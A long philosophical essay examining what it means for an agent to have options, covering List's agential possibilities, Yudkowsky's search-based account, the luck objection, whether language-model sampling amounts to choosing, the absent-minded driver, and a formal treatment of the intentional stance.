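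Suppose a hiker reaches a fork in a trail. She believes both branches lead to the hut, and slightly prefers the left one because it is shadier. Call this macro-state *M*. Many micro-states are compatible with *M*, and two of them, *a* and *b*, differ only in the positions of a few ions in one brain cell. Under deterministic laws, she goes left if she starts in *a* and right if she starts in *b*.

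| Level | State at the fork | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | *a* | left |
| Physical | *b* | right |
| Agential | *M* | left or right |

List defines determinism as the condition that any two possible histories that agree up to some time also agree at all later times. The physical histories through *a* and *b* satisfy this condition because they already differ at the fork. The agential histories "*M*, then left" and "*M*, then right" do not satisfy it, provided that they also agree before the fork, because they are the same until the hiker sets off and differ afterwards. The same system is therefore deterministic in its micro-states and indeterministic in its macro-states, without breaking any physical law.

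List defines an act as possible at a given time if it happens in some possible history that matches the actual one up to that time. If the hiker is in *a*, only going left is possible when we compare physical histories, but going right is also possible when we compare agential histories. List therefore rejects the consequence argument, which assumes that if only one future is physically possible, then only one act is possible for the agent.

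List finds support in how people use the word "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued in 1977 that "can" always means "can in view of" something, which the speaker often leaves out. In view of the available transport, one can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus, but in view of the money in one's wallet, perhaps only by bus. Kratzer imagines a judge who wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a philosopher who tells him that, given the whole situation, the answer is trivially no, which doesn't address what the judge was asking. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, also thinks that compatibilists should make more use of this flexibility, though he calls List's agent-level version questionable.

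Kratzer's point shows that there are many kinds of possibility, but not that the agential kind is the one that matters. To argue for that, List turns to the human sciences. Decision theory gives every agent a set of possible acts, and adding or removing an act can change what the theory predicts even if the agent never picks it. For example, a restaurant may sell more of its second most expensive wine after it adds a more expensive one that nobody orders. List thinks such effects are hard to make sense of unless the agent could, in at least a thin sense, have chosen the extra option. He holds that we should believe in whatever our best theories of a subject require, and that this includes alternatives for choice.

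List's view could turn out to be false. If psychologists found a deterministic theory of human behaviour, in which a person's macro-state allowed only one act at a time, he would give up the claim that people can do otherwise. He thinks this is unlikely, because factors such as genes, upbringing and income rarely explain more than part of the variation in what people do.

### The coin passes too

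A tossed coin also has a macro-state with two possible futures. "Spinning, a metre above the table" covers some micro-states that lead to heads and others that lead to tails. The number-doubling rule that Nolland describes also branches once we record only 0s and 1s. Neither the coin nor the rule has any options. Almost anything unpredictable will branch if we describe it coarsely enough, so coarse description can't be what gives the hiker her options.

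List is aware of the problem, and points out at the end of his 2012 paper that the same model shows how chance can arise in a deterministic world. In *Agential possibilities*, he argues against people who look for free will in quantum events. He says that an agent needs forks "amongst which we can choose", not just the different outcomes of a random process. The same objection can be made to his own model, using the example of the coin.

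His answer is that branching is only one of the things that free will requires. List sets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

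By List's explanatory test, the coin fails on agency and control, since nobody explains heads by what the coin wanted.

This deals with the coin, but it also shows that the two levels of description are not enough to establish that a system has options. The relation between *a*, *b* and *M* is the same for the coin as for the hiker. Her branches are options because she is an agent, and List has to establish her agency separately, from the success of explanations that treat her as an agent. The two-level model only removes an apparent contradiction between having two options and obeying deterministic laws.

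The hiker raises a further problem that the coin doesn't. Her beliefs and desires are part of *M*, which is compatible with both branches, so a few ions settle which way she goes, and her beliefs and desires don't. List calls this the worry that her choice is a "fluke", and he answers it by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what is rational for her. His example is Martin Luther, who refused to take back his criticism of the Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but that only refusing fitted his convictions. *Two Intuitions about Free Will* (List and Rabinowicz, 2014) accordingly discusses free will as requiring both alternatives and a choice that the agent intentionally endorses. List accepts that agents generally can't both do otherwise and endorse doing so. Luther's freedom therefore depends on an unattractive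 alternative, which was to betray his convictions.

### Has List changed the question?

Several critics argue that physical determinism still threatens the hiker's alternatives. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, contends that List is still committed to the kind of hypothetical possibility that he rejected in the conditional analysis. Someone might think so because the hiker is actually in micro-state *a*, and List's claim that she could go right relies on the fact that she would go right if she were in *b*.

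Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, claims to refute List with a simple probabilistic model, built on List's own assumptions, that connects determinism at the physical level with the impossibility of doing otherwise at the agential level. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose that, given *M*, the hiker goes left with probability 0.9. Given *a*, the probability is 1, and it is still 1 given both *a* and *M*, because any system in micro-state *a* is also in macro-state *M*. List would say that anyone who brings in *a* has left the level at which people make choices. But *a* is still a fact about the hiker, and given *a* she has no chance of going right.

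*Compatibilist Libertarianism* supports this point with the "atomic slit case", in which it finds that physical information bears on what is possible for an agent. A more everyday case might be a hiker with a microscopic weakness in an artery, who would collapse if she started up the steeper trail on the right. She has the same psychology, and so the same macro-state, as hikers with sound arteries, some of whom go right. By List's definition, going right is therefore possible for her too. Most of us would say that it isn't, and that she just doesn't know it. In a footnote, List considers also requiring that she would succeed if she tried. This gives the right answer about the artery, but it brings back the conditional analysis as a second test.

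These objections show that agential possibility is different from the kind of possibility van Inwagen was asking about, not that it is incoherent. List wouldn't deny the difference, since he thinks physics is the wrong place to look for an agent's options. The disagreement is over which kind of possibility responsibility depends on. Someone who only wants to know what "option" means in a model of a robot doesn't need to settle that, and can take a simpler approach.

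### Options as entries in a search

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with the planning programs of early AI research. Such a program has a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that each turn one state into another. One method, called forward chaining, builds a list of states that can be reached from the starting state. If the program starts in San Jose and can get from there to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds both cities to the list. It lists San Francisco without driving there, and may never drive there. Once the goal is on the list, the program has a plan.

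To choose between actions, the program has to work out what each would lead to. Suppose it predicts that *A* would lead to *X* and *B* would lead to *Y*. It ranks *Y* above *X*, so it does *B*. A deterministic program was always going to do *B*, but it could only reach that choice by representing *A* as well. For Yudkowsky, this is what "I could do either" means. Gary Drescher had drawn a related distinction in *Good and Real* (2006), between a machine that matches situations to responses and a "choice machine" that compares the expected results of alternative actions.

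Yudkowsky also explains why determinism seems to take options away. A planner needs a way to rule things out. Suppose the task is to cover a board of 24 cells with 12 dominoes, and the cells can be coloured grey and yellow so that every domino covers one of each. If the board has more grey cells than yellow ones, no arrangement will work, so there is no point in searching for one. Yudkowsky thinks that people who hear that the world is deterministic put every action except one in the same category as covering this board. But nobody can cover the board, whatever they do, whereas a planner would have taken a rejected action if it had ranked that action higher. In this sense, a man with no wish to die could jump off a cliff, even if it is physically impossible that he will.

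This account differs usefully from the conditional analysis, though the two may look alike and Yudkowsky does say that the key phrase is "if I wanted". The entry for the rejected action is part of the machine's actual state before it acts, so an engineer can find it in memory without considering another possible world.

The account does less well with the man and the red sweets. If his aversion keeps "take a red one" from ever coming to mind, then it wasn't one of his options, which seems right. But if he does think of it and the aversion makes him reject it every time, it still counts as an option, just like the green sweet he rejected because he doesn't care for lime. Someone who thinks the aversion takes away his freedom will want an account that treats the red and green sweets differently.

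A search can also include options the system doesn't have. If a locked gate blocks the robot's right-hand path but isn't on its map, the search may still include "go right", even though the robot couldn't get through if it tried. So we can use the search to identify which options a system takes itself to have, but we need something like the conditional analysis to check whether it has them.

Finally, Yudkowsky overstates the need for search in decision-making. He says that one can't write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can output, but the neural network trained to imitate a chess program might do that. On this account, the network would have no options, even though it plays the same moves as the program.

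### Not knowing until one has decided

Yudkowsky adds that an algorithm can't identify which of the actions it is considering it will take until it has finished running. Some philosophers and physicists make this limit central to their account. They hold that the future is open to someone deliberating because she can't know the result in advance, even if physical laws have fixed it.

In "A Turing test for free will" (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd argues mathematically that, in general, a decision-maker can find out what it will decide only by deciding. He builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose there were a perfect predictor, a program that takes the description of any decision-maker and correctly predicts whether it will decide "yes" or "no". We could then build a decision-maker that runs the predictor on itself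 and decides the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so a perfect predictor cannot exist. Lloyd also argues that, even for decisions that are sure to arrive within a time limit, no general method can always predict the outcome faster than the decision-maker reaches it. Many particular decision-makers are still easy to predict, because these results only rule out methods that work for all of them.

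The philosopher Jenann Ismael has described a similar device that needs no advanced computing. A lamp detects a prediction about itself on a screen and does the opposite, so it stays off if the screen shows "on". The lamp can be entirely deterministic, and an observer who keeps her prediction to herself can be right every time, but any prediction she puts on the screen will be wrong. Determinism therefore doesn't guarantee that a system can be given a correct prediction of its own behaviour. Ismael's *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism* addresses the related worry that, if determinism were true, a chain of earlier causes would compel our choices.

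Not knowing the outcome isn't enough to give me options, however. When a coin has landed under somebody's hand, it could be heads or tails as far as I know, but I can't choose which. Deliberation is special because the outcome depends on it. Concluding that the coin is heads doesn't affect the coin, but if I conclude that I should have coffee, I usually have coffee.

Having an option doesn't always require not knowing what you will choose. List dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else at restaurants. His friends can predict this, and presumably so can he. He still thinks he has a choice, and it would be odd to say he lost it by learning his own habits. So not knowing is a poor definition of having options, but it helps explain why a believer in determinism has no reason to stop deliberating. If the laws have fixed that someone will choose coffee, they have normally done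 so through that person's thinking about what to drink.

### The robot at the fork again

The robot has only one option by List's test, but two by Yudkowsky's. Its macro-state includes its two time estimates, its goal and its selection rule. An enormous number of micro-states share this macro-state, since it leaves out the exact positions of the electrons in the robot's chips. But as long as the hardware works, the robot goes left from every one of them. The robot is deterministic in its macro-states as well as its micro-states, and List says that determinism in macro-states removes the ability to do otherwise. On Yudkowsky's account, the right-hand path is also an option because the robot's program stores an estimate for it and compares it with the estimate for the left-hand path.

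Describing the robot more coarsely, as "at the fork and wanting to arrive soon", would restore its alternatives, but it would leave out the robot's beliefs, which a choice model has to include. Robots with estimates of 40 and 55 would share a macro-state with robots whose estimates are 70 and 55, and some robots in that macro-state would go right. There are also a few micro-states in which a stray particle is about to flip a bit in memory and send the robot right. On List's definition, that makes going right possible, but as a malfunction.

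Two arguments that List uses together also give different results for the robot. The first is that macro-states can branch even if micro-states don't. The second is that whenever we explain something as a choosing agent, we presuppose that it has alternatives. The two agree for people, who sometimes act against their own preferences, because a theory of human behaviour has to allow for that. But the choice model of the robot lists two options and predicts with certainty which one it will take, so it presupposes alternatives without any branching. List could say that the robot is too simple to count as a choosing agent, but a far more complex planner with a strict selection rule would raise the same difficulty.

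Yudkowsky's answer is more useful for a choice model. The robot went left because 55 is more than 40. That explanation needs an entry for the right-hand path, but it doesn't need any chance that the robot will take that path. An engineer can test the entry's effect by deleting it. When the left estimate is 40, the robot goes left with or without the entry. If that estimate rises to 70, the robot turns right only if it has the entry.

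## Does randomness turn a mechanism into a chooser?

By List's test, the robot at the fork would gain a second option if a random number generator overrode its comparison of the two paths one time in ten. But the robot would also perform slightly worse, and its beliefs and goals would not explain why it took the longer path today and the shorter one yesterday.

### The luck objection

Philosophers raise the same problem for people and call it the luck objection. Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, gives the example of Maddy, who gets up from a comfortable couch to fetch a beer, though she almost stays put. If her thirst, her comfort and everything else about her leave open whether she gets up, then it seems to be luck that she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a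 version that some philosophers use to argue that free acts must have no cause. They say that if earlier events cause an act only with some probability, then chance determines whether it happens, rather than the agent.

Van Inwagen, whose consequence argument is about determinism, has also raised this objection against indeterminism. He imagines God returning the universe to exactly the same state many times and letting it run. Suppose Maddy gets up in 700 of 1,000 replays and stays put in the other 300. Until the replays diverge, she is the same in both groups.

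The replays show that chance adds variation to what Maddy does without adding to her control over it, but they don't show that she has no control. Her thirst has a large effect on the odds, since without it she might have got up in only 10 replays. However, her thirst can't explain why this replay is one of the 700 in which she got up.

### Kane's two efforts

Libertarians about free will (unrelated to political libertarians) think that people act freely and that they couldn't if determinism were true. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) argues that free will requires ultimate responsibility, the power to be the original source of at least some of our purposes. He also argues that an undetermined choice can give us this power without being a matter of luck.

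Kane's best-known example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees somebody being attacked in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. Kane describes her as making two efforts at once, each interfering with the other, and the conflict creates enough noise in her brain to leave the result undetermined. Whichever effort wins, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, for her own reasons, unlike someone whose arm twitches. Kane calls such choices self-forming actions because they help make her the sort of person who stops to help or the sort who doesn't.

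The philosopher Neil Campbell sorts the objections to this view into groups. Some critics ask why she helped *rather than* going to the meeting, since she had reasons for both. Others object that trying to do two incompatible things at once is incoherent, or that she would be responsible for too much, including the effort that failed. A third group thinks that Kane puts the indeterminism in the wrong place.

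Randolph Clarke makes the simpler criticism that Kane's agent exercises exactly the same active control as an agent in a compatibilist account, and that Kane adds only the absence of a determining cause. Bob Doyle, who quotes Clarke on his website Information Philosopher, accepts that some control is lost but thinks the gain in freedom is worth more.

Clarke seems to be right about control. Suppose the delivery robot has two goals, speed and saving battery, which favour different paths, and a random draw decides between them. Whichever path the robot takes serves one of its goals, but that would also be true if it always chose speed. With the draw, the robot's earlier state no longer determines its path. That matters a great deal to someone who already thinks determinism takes away responsibility, but it gives nobody else a reason to credit the robot with more choice.

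### Chance proposes, evaluation selects

Other defenders of chance put it earlier in the process. In a two-stage model, chance affects which ideas come to mind, and the agent then evaluates them and picks one. William James suggested something like this in 1884. Dennett sketched a version in 1978, although he didn't think free will needed it. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defends another in *Free Agents* (2023), in which noise in the brain helps generate possible actions and the organism selects among them for its own reasons.

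If options come to mind by chance and the agent then accepts or rejects them according to its goals, this process avoids the most serious part of the luck objection. For example, if a cruel remark comes to mind by chance and I reject it, the chance event did no harm.

Suppose the robot has ten routes to a destination and time to estimate only three. It draws three at random and takes the fastest. If we rank the routes from 1 (fastest) to 10, the route it takes has an average rank of 2.75, compared with 5.5 if it took a route at random. The whole improvement comes from the evaluation. The robot would do equally well on average if it evaluated three routes that the engineer had picked in advance without knowing anything about them.

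Random proposals become useful when the robot makes the trip many times and remembers the results. A robot that draws new routes each time will eventually try all ten, so it can find any better route that it would miss by always considering the same three. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) describes the same trade-off at a restaurant, where a diner can order a dish that she knows is good or try one that might be better. The paper also mentions AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level and randomises which moves it explores before it settles on one. Chance is therefore useful in two-stage models, but a deterministic machine can get the same benefit from a pseudo-random number generator, since any source of variety would do.

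Chance can also come after evaluation. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) compares decisions to a way of rounding numbers in which 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise. The decision-maker starts with even odds and adjusts them based on past analyses, past decisions and their consequences. It can therefore always decide immediately and needn't spend much energy on unimportant decisions. Most language models also produce text by setting odds through evaluation and then picking at random according to those odds.

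### How a language model picks a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token in its vocabulary, it computes a score for how well that token would continue the text so far. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *sᵢ*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature and the sum runs over every token *j*. Sampling means drawing the next token at random with these probabilities. The model then adds the token to the text and computes new scores.

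Suppose the text so far is "At the fork, the robot turned", and that only three tokens are possible:

| Token | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| right | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| around | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

At temperature 1, for example, tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first token's probability is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or about 0.67. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together, but the tokens' ranking stays the same.

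### The economists' formula

With *T* set to 1, the softmax is the same formula as the multinomial logit, which economists use to model human choice. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden used such models to forecast how many people would ride a new rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area. If a commuter's utilities for the car, the bus and the train are 2, 1 and 0, the model gives a probability of 0.67 that she will drive.

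Economists derive the formula from a model of choice in which the commuter adds a random term to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probabilities exactly match the softmax. A programmer can sample from a language model in the same way, by adding Gumbel noise to each score and taking the highest. So we can describe the same output as a random draw or as the choice of the best option.

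The softmax formula isn't enough to make a language model a chooser, because it also describes molecules. In physics it is called the Boltzmann distribution, and it gives the probability that a molecule is in each of its possible energy states. (The softmax's "temperature" gets its name from this use.) Molecules in a warm gas are more likely to be in low-energy states, but no one thinks they prefer those states.

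The formula can also describe people who are irrational. Suppose half of a population has circular preferences, picking tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, while the other half has the opposite preferences. For any two drinks, half of the population picks each, as the logit predicts for drinks of equal utility. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) shows that data can fit a random utility model even when some, or in one example all, of the people who produced them are irrational.

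The random term can stand for different things, too. An economist may use it for whatever she can't observe, such as the commuter's heavy suitcase. The commuter herself needn't be random in that case. In *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2025) derive the same kind of choices by assuming that people recall a random subset of their experiences. To find out whether the commuter or the language model is choosing, we have to look at where the scores and the noise come from.

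### What Keshet's argument shows

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that sampling doesn't make a language model a chooser. The same prompt may produce different outputs, but he thinks these are only draws from a distribution the model has learned. In his words, "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship." This is part of a larger argument that language models are not morally responsible for what they write.

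He is right about the draw itself. To sample at temperature 1, the software can generate a number between 0 and 1 and write "left" if it is below 0.67, "right" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "around" otherwise. Where the paths lead plays no part in this step. The number usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, as in the chess programs, so the same starting number should give the same text with the same hardware and settings. An engineer could replace the generator with a device that measures radioactive decay, and readers couldn't tell the difference. It would be strange if this replacement turned the model into a chooser.

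But the random draw comes after nearly all of the computation. Suppose we add to the prompt that the left path is flooded, and the scores for "left", "right" and "around" change from 2, 1 and 0 to −1, 1 and 0. The probability of "left" falls from 0.67 to 0.09, and "right" rises to 0.67. The sampling procedure hasn't changed, so the difference must come from the computation that produced the scores. That computation might compare the two paths, or it might follow some shallow pattern about the word "flooded". We can't tell which from Keshet's point about sampling.

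Keshet has other reasons for denying that the earlier computation involves choice. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so he thinks the model learns statistical regularities rather than meaning and doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who point out that accurate beliefs may be very useful for predicting tokens. If so, training could produce internal states that work as beliefs. Whether it has is mostly an empirical question.

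We can also switch the randomness off. In greedy decoding, which Keshet lists among the sampling strategies, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Our model would write "left" every time. Someone who thought sampling made it a chooser would have to say that it stops choosing when a user sets the temperature to zero, even though it computes the same scores for the same text. Keshet doesn't think greedy decoding would make it a chooser either, since he holds that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, not on indeterminism. His argument about sampling therefore refutes one reason for calling language models choosers, but doesn't settle whether they are.

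Some software for running language models samples several answers to a problem and then selects one, which resembles the two-stage models of free will. Keshet replies that the selection usually depends on likelihood, consistency or an outside scoring procedure, and not on an assessment of reasons. How much this matters depends on the procedure. Suppose each answer has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers are the same. If the software samples five answers and takes the most common, it will be right only 32% of the time, less often than with a single answer. If it can instead check whether each answer is right and keep a right one, it will be right 92% of the time. The random draws are the same in both cases, but only the second procedure selects an answer because it is correct.

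### The absent-minded driver

So far, it has seemed that a good chooser would rather avoid randomness, except as a source of ideas. A simple argument from decision theory supports this view. If one option has an expected value of 10 and another has an expected value of 6, tossing a coin between them has an expected value of 8. Mixing options gives an average of their values, which can't be higher than the best of them.

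*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a case in which randomising does help. A driver in a bar is planning his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows he is absent-minded and that, when he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he won't be able to tell which exit it is.

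Because the exits look the same to him, any fixed policy has to treat them in the same way. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always drives on, he gets 1. He can't plan to reach home. But suppose he drives on with probability *p* at each exit. He then takes the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, takes the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

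0 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p*(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

A coin toss at each exit (*p* = 1/2) gives 1.25. The best value is *p* = 2/3, which gives 4/3. With this policy, he ends up in the disastrous area a third of the time, gets home two times in nine, and sleeps at the motel four times in nine.

The driver has to randomise afresh at each exit. If he tosses a coin once in the bar to decide whether he will always exit or always drive on, his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1, as the simple argument predicts. The argument fails for fresh draws because they let him drive past the first exit and take the second. That route gets him home, and no mixture of the two fixed policies produces it.

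Piccione and Rubinstein thought the case was paradoxical, because the driver seems to have a reason to change his plan once he reaches an exit. If he follows the best policy, he should think there is a 60% chance that he is at the first exit, since he always reaches the first and reaches the second only two times in three. They calculated that, given this belief, he would do better to drive on with probability 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. The driver can decide only what to do at the exit in front of him, and should take his behaviour at the other one as given. If he is at the first exit, leaving is worth 0 and driving on is worth 2, because he will then get 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise. If he is at the second exit, leaving is worth 4 and driving on is worth 1. Weighted by 60% and 40%, both actions are worth 1.6,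 so he has no reason to change his plan.

But the driver has no reason to obey the random draw on this occasion either, since both actions are equally good. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) considers several justifications for acting at random and concludes that acting this way is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences. The driver's reasons support the odds of two to one, but they don't favour either leaving at this exit or driving past it.

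### Randomness in place of memory

With a little memory, such as a mark made on his hand at the first exit, the driver would pass that exit, take the second and get 4. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every fixed policy only if the decision-maker may face the same situation twice without being able to tell the occasions apart. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) reach the related result that if nothing limits which policies a system can follow, only a deterministic policy can be the single best one for a goal.

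Icard argues that such limits are common, because every real agent receives far more information than it can store. One of his examples is a driver who will meet 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each sign, there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20. Each stop adds more wear to the car than the last, so *K* stops cost 1.1 to the power *K*. With a perfect memory, the driver should stop 32 times and skip 3 signs, at an expected cost of about 27.1. If she can't remember what she has already done, always stopping costs 28.1, while skipping each sign with a probability of 10% has an expected cost of about 27.4, which recovers most of what she loses by forgetting.

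Pigeons seem to make a similar adjustment. In experiments by Armando Machado, which Icard describes, pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got food for producing every short sequence of pecks equally often. When the sequences were one peck long, they learned to alternate keys. For sequences of two, they learned to repeat left, left, right, right. For sequences of three, the ideal pattern is eight pecks long, and none of the birds learned it. Almost all of them began to peck in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from random. Random pecking works nearly as well as the ideal pattern and requires no memory of earlier pecks.

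Icard's other reason to randomise is that thinking takes time. A footballer taking a penalty can't work out in one second what the goalkeeper expects, but if he picks a side at random, he knows the goalkeeper can't outguess him. Randomising can be sensible in both cases, but Icard notes that an agent who lets a chance device settle an action gives up some of the authorship of that action, which is close to what Keshet says about sampling. The agent can still choose whether to use the device and what odds to give it.

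Like the driver, a language model has limited memory. It can read what it has already written in a conversation, but without added memory it has no access to its other conversations. If a thousand people ask it in the same words to name a puppy, greedy decoding will give them all the same name, and sampling will vary the names. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation that fits this case well, in which a forgetful decision-maker is an organisation whose many agents all follow the same instructions and can't communicate. Randomising is then a good policy for the organisation. But the engineers or users who set the temperature usually choose that policy, and the model only supplies the scores.

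## If any behaviour can be described as goal-seeking, what does the description add?

The robot at the fork, the chess computer and the absent-minded driver all had obvious goals. But if we can pick any goal, we can fit a choice model to anything. We can say that a stone falls because it wants to be on the ground, and then lies still because it has what it wanted. The triviality problem is that if some choice model fits every system, we learn nothing about a particular system by finding that one fits it.

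Dennett's lectern raised a similar difficulty, which we could resolve by requiring predictions we didn't already have. The stone's goal does slightly better than the lectern's, since it correctly predicts what will happen to a stone we haven't dropped yet. Some laws of physics also look much more like goals than anything we would invent for a stone.

### Light and thrown balls

In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat proposed that light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. Suppose a lamp hangs 1 metre above a pond, and a coin lies 1 metre below the surface and 1 metre to one side. A straight line from the lamp to the coin would cross the surface 50 centimetres along. But light is about 1.33 times slower in water than in air, so the quickest path runs further through the air. The light follows this path and enters the water about 59 centimetres along.

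Mechanics has a similar principle, which concerns a quantity called action. To find the action of a ball's path, we take its energy of motion minus its energy of height at each moment, and add up the results over the whole flight. Suppose the ball leaves a hand and returns to it *T* seconds later. We can compare paths in which its height at time *t* is *at*(*T* − *t*), where a larger *a* means a higher throw. For a ball of mass *m*, the action is

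*mT*³(*a*² − *ga*)/6

This is smallest when *a* = *g*/2, so a ball that comes back after one second should rise about 1.2 metres. Newton's laws give the same path.

The principle doesn't explain why the ball comes back to the hand after one second, because we assumed that it would and asked only how it got there. It therefore gives us no reason to say that the ball aims for the hand and economises on action along the way. We can describe the same motion without assuming the ball's return by using Newton's laws in their usual form, where we start from the ball's initial velocity and work out when it will come back.

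"Least" is also slightly wrong, because both principles require that small changes to the path make almost no difference to the total, which is true of a maximum as well as a minimum. With some curved mirrors, light reflects from the point that makes its journey longer than reflecting from any nearby point would, so it doesn't behave as if it wanted to save time.

A law in this form also lacks most of what a choice model contains. It doesn't include beliefs, because the calculation uses the actual speed of light in water and not an estimate of it. Without beliefs, it can't describe errors like that of the delivery robot, which can head for a locked gate because its map is out of date.

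Light also does not adjust when the route to its supposed goal changes. If somebody moves the coin just after the light has left the lamp, the light still arrives where the coin used to be. William James made this point in 1890 about iron filings, which move towards a magnet as directly as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If a card blocks their way, the filings stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo soon finds a way round a wall.

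These contrasts are useful only if we hold the goal fixed. Someone who insisted that the filings seek a goal could say that they want to touch the magnet when nothing is in the way, and to press against the card when it is in the way. With a goal that flexible, nothing the filings did could count as a failure.

### Every routine is the best way to do something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give this manoeuvre a mathematical form in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system only by its inputs and outputs, using an object they call a transducer. At each step, a transducer assigns a probability to every possible output. The output that occurs and the input that arrives then determine another transducer, which describes the remaining steps.

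A transducer that takes in sensor readings and produces actions is a policy. It specifies what the system would do after every possible series of readings, including those that never happen. The framework therefore assumes an observer who knows everything about the system's behaviour but doesn't need to know how it works inside.

This observer imagines an environment for the system. The environment is also a transducer, but it takes in the system's actions and produces sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system can't see. The observer supposes that the system's goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. If no other policy would do better than the system's own in the imagined environment, that environment is a permissible attribution. We can consistently treat the system as believing it is in that environment and trying to succeed there.

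The imagined environment needn't resemble the system's real surroundings. A robot that drives round an empty car park all night could be acting perfectly for a world in which a parcel sometimes appears there. The imagined environment specifies both what the robot expects and what counts as success, so the description assigns goals and beliefs together.

Permissible attributions are easy to find. If we imagine an environment where no policy can succeed, all policies do equally well, so the attribution suits every system. A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy can meet this requirement for some environment if and only if it is deterministic.

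The companion paper gives the construction. Suppose a toy car turns left, turns right, goes straight, and repeats this routine for ever, whatever its sensors detect. McGregor and colleagues would build an environment that gives the toy a 3/4 chance of success at each step until it departs from the routine, after which success is impossible. The toy still has its 3/4 chance on the step where it departs, because it and the environment act at the same moment.

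| First departure from the routine | Chances of success it gets | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Step 2 | 2 | 15/16 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 63/64 |
| Never | No limit | 1 |

A toy that departs from the routine at the third step fails only if it misses all three of its chances, which has probability (1/4)³ = 1/64. A toy that departs later is less likely to fail, but only one that never departs is sure to succeed. The routine is therefore the only optimal one, and we can say the toy believes that any other movement would permanently end its chances of success.

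The figure of 3/4 is arbitrary, but it has to be strictly between 0 and 1. If success were certain at the first step, what the toy did afterwards wouldn't affect its success, and its routine would no longer be the only best one. For the same reason, the environment has to make every sensor reading possible. A policy includes a response to every reading, so if one never occurred, changing only the response to it would give a different policy that did just as well.

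Random policies generally fail the stricter requirement because randomising only averages the results of deterministic policies. They can meet it only when something restricts the choice of policy, as the absent-minded driver's forgetfulness did.

McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Anything deterministic behaves optimally for some goal, so this can't distinguish agents from stones and toys. The researchers regard this as a challenge for statistical tests that try to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour.

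The theorem is less damaging to the intentional stance than it may sound. It shows that a suitable goal always exists, but the goal it supplies is useless for prediction. To write down the toy's environment, we first have to write down the toy's entire routine, and then there is nothing left to predict.

Dennett holds that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues describe this idea as a crucial missing component of their work. Their framework identifies which attributions are consistent with a policy, but has no way to rank them. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent with a goal like the toy agent's, and suspect that a way to rank attributions may lie in the limits on what an agent can remember and compute.

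### A doorbell she can't hear

The framework also shows how hard it is to infer beliefs from behaviour. Suppose a visitor rings a doorbell that works nine times in ten, but she can't hear from outside whether it rang. She then knocks, which makes sense even though the bell probably rang. If it did, her host is already coming and it doesn't matter what she does next, so she should do whatever would help if it didn't.

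McGregor and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If a policy is optimal for an environment, after any exchange of actions and readings the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, but it also assumes that the system hasn't yet succeeded, even if it probably has. An observer who applied this update to the visitor would say she now believes the bell is broken.

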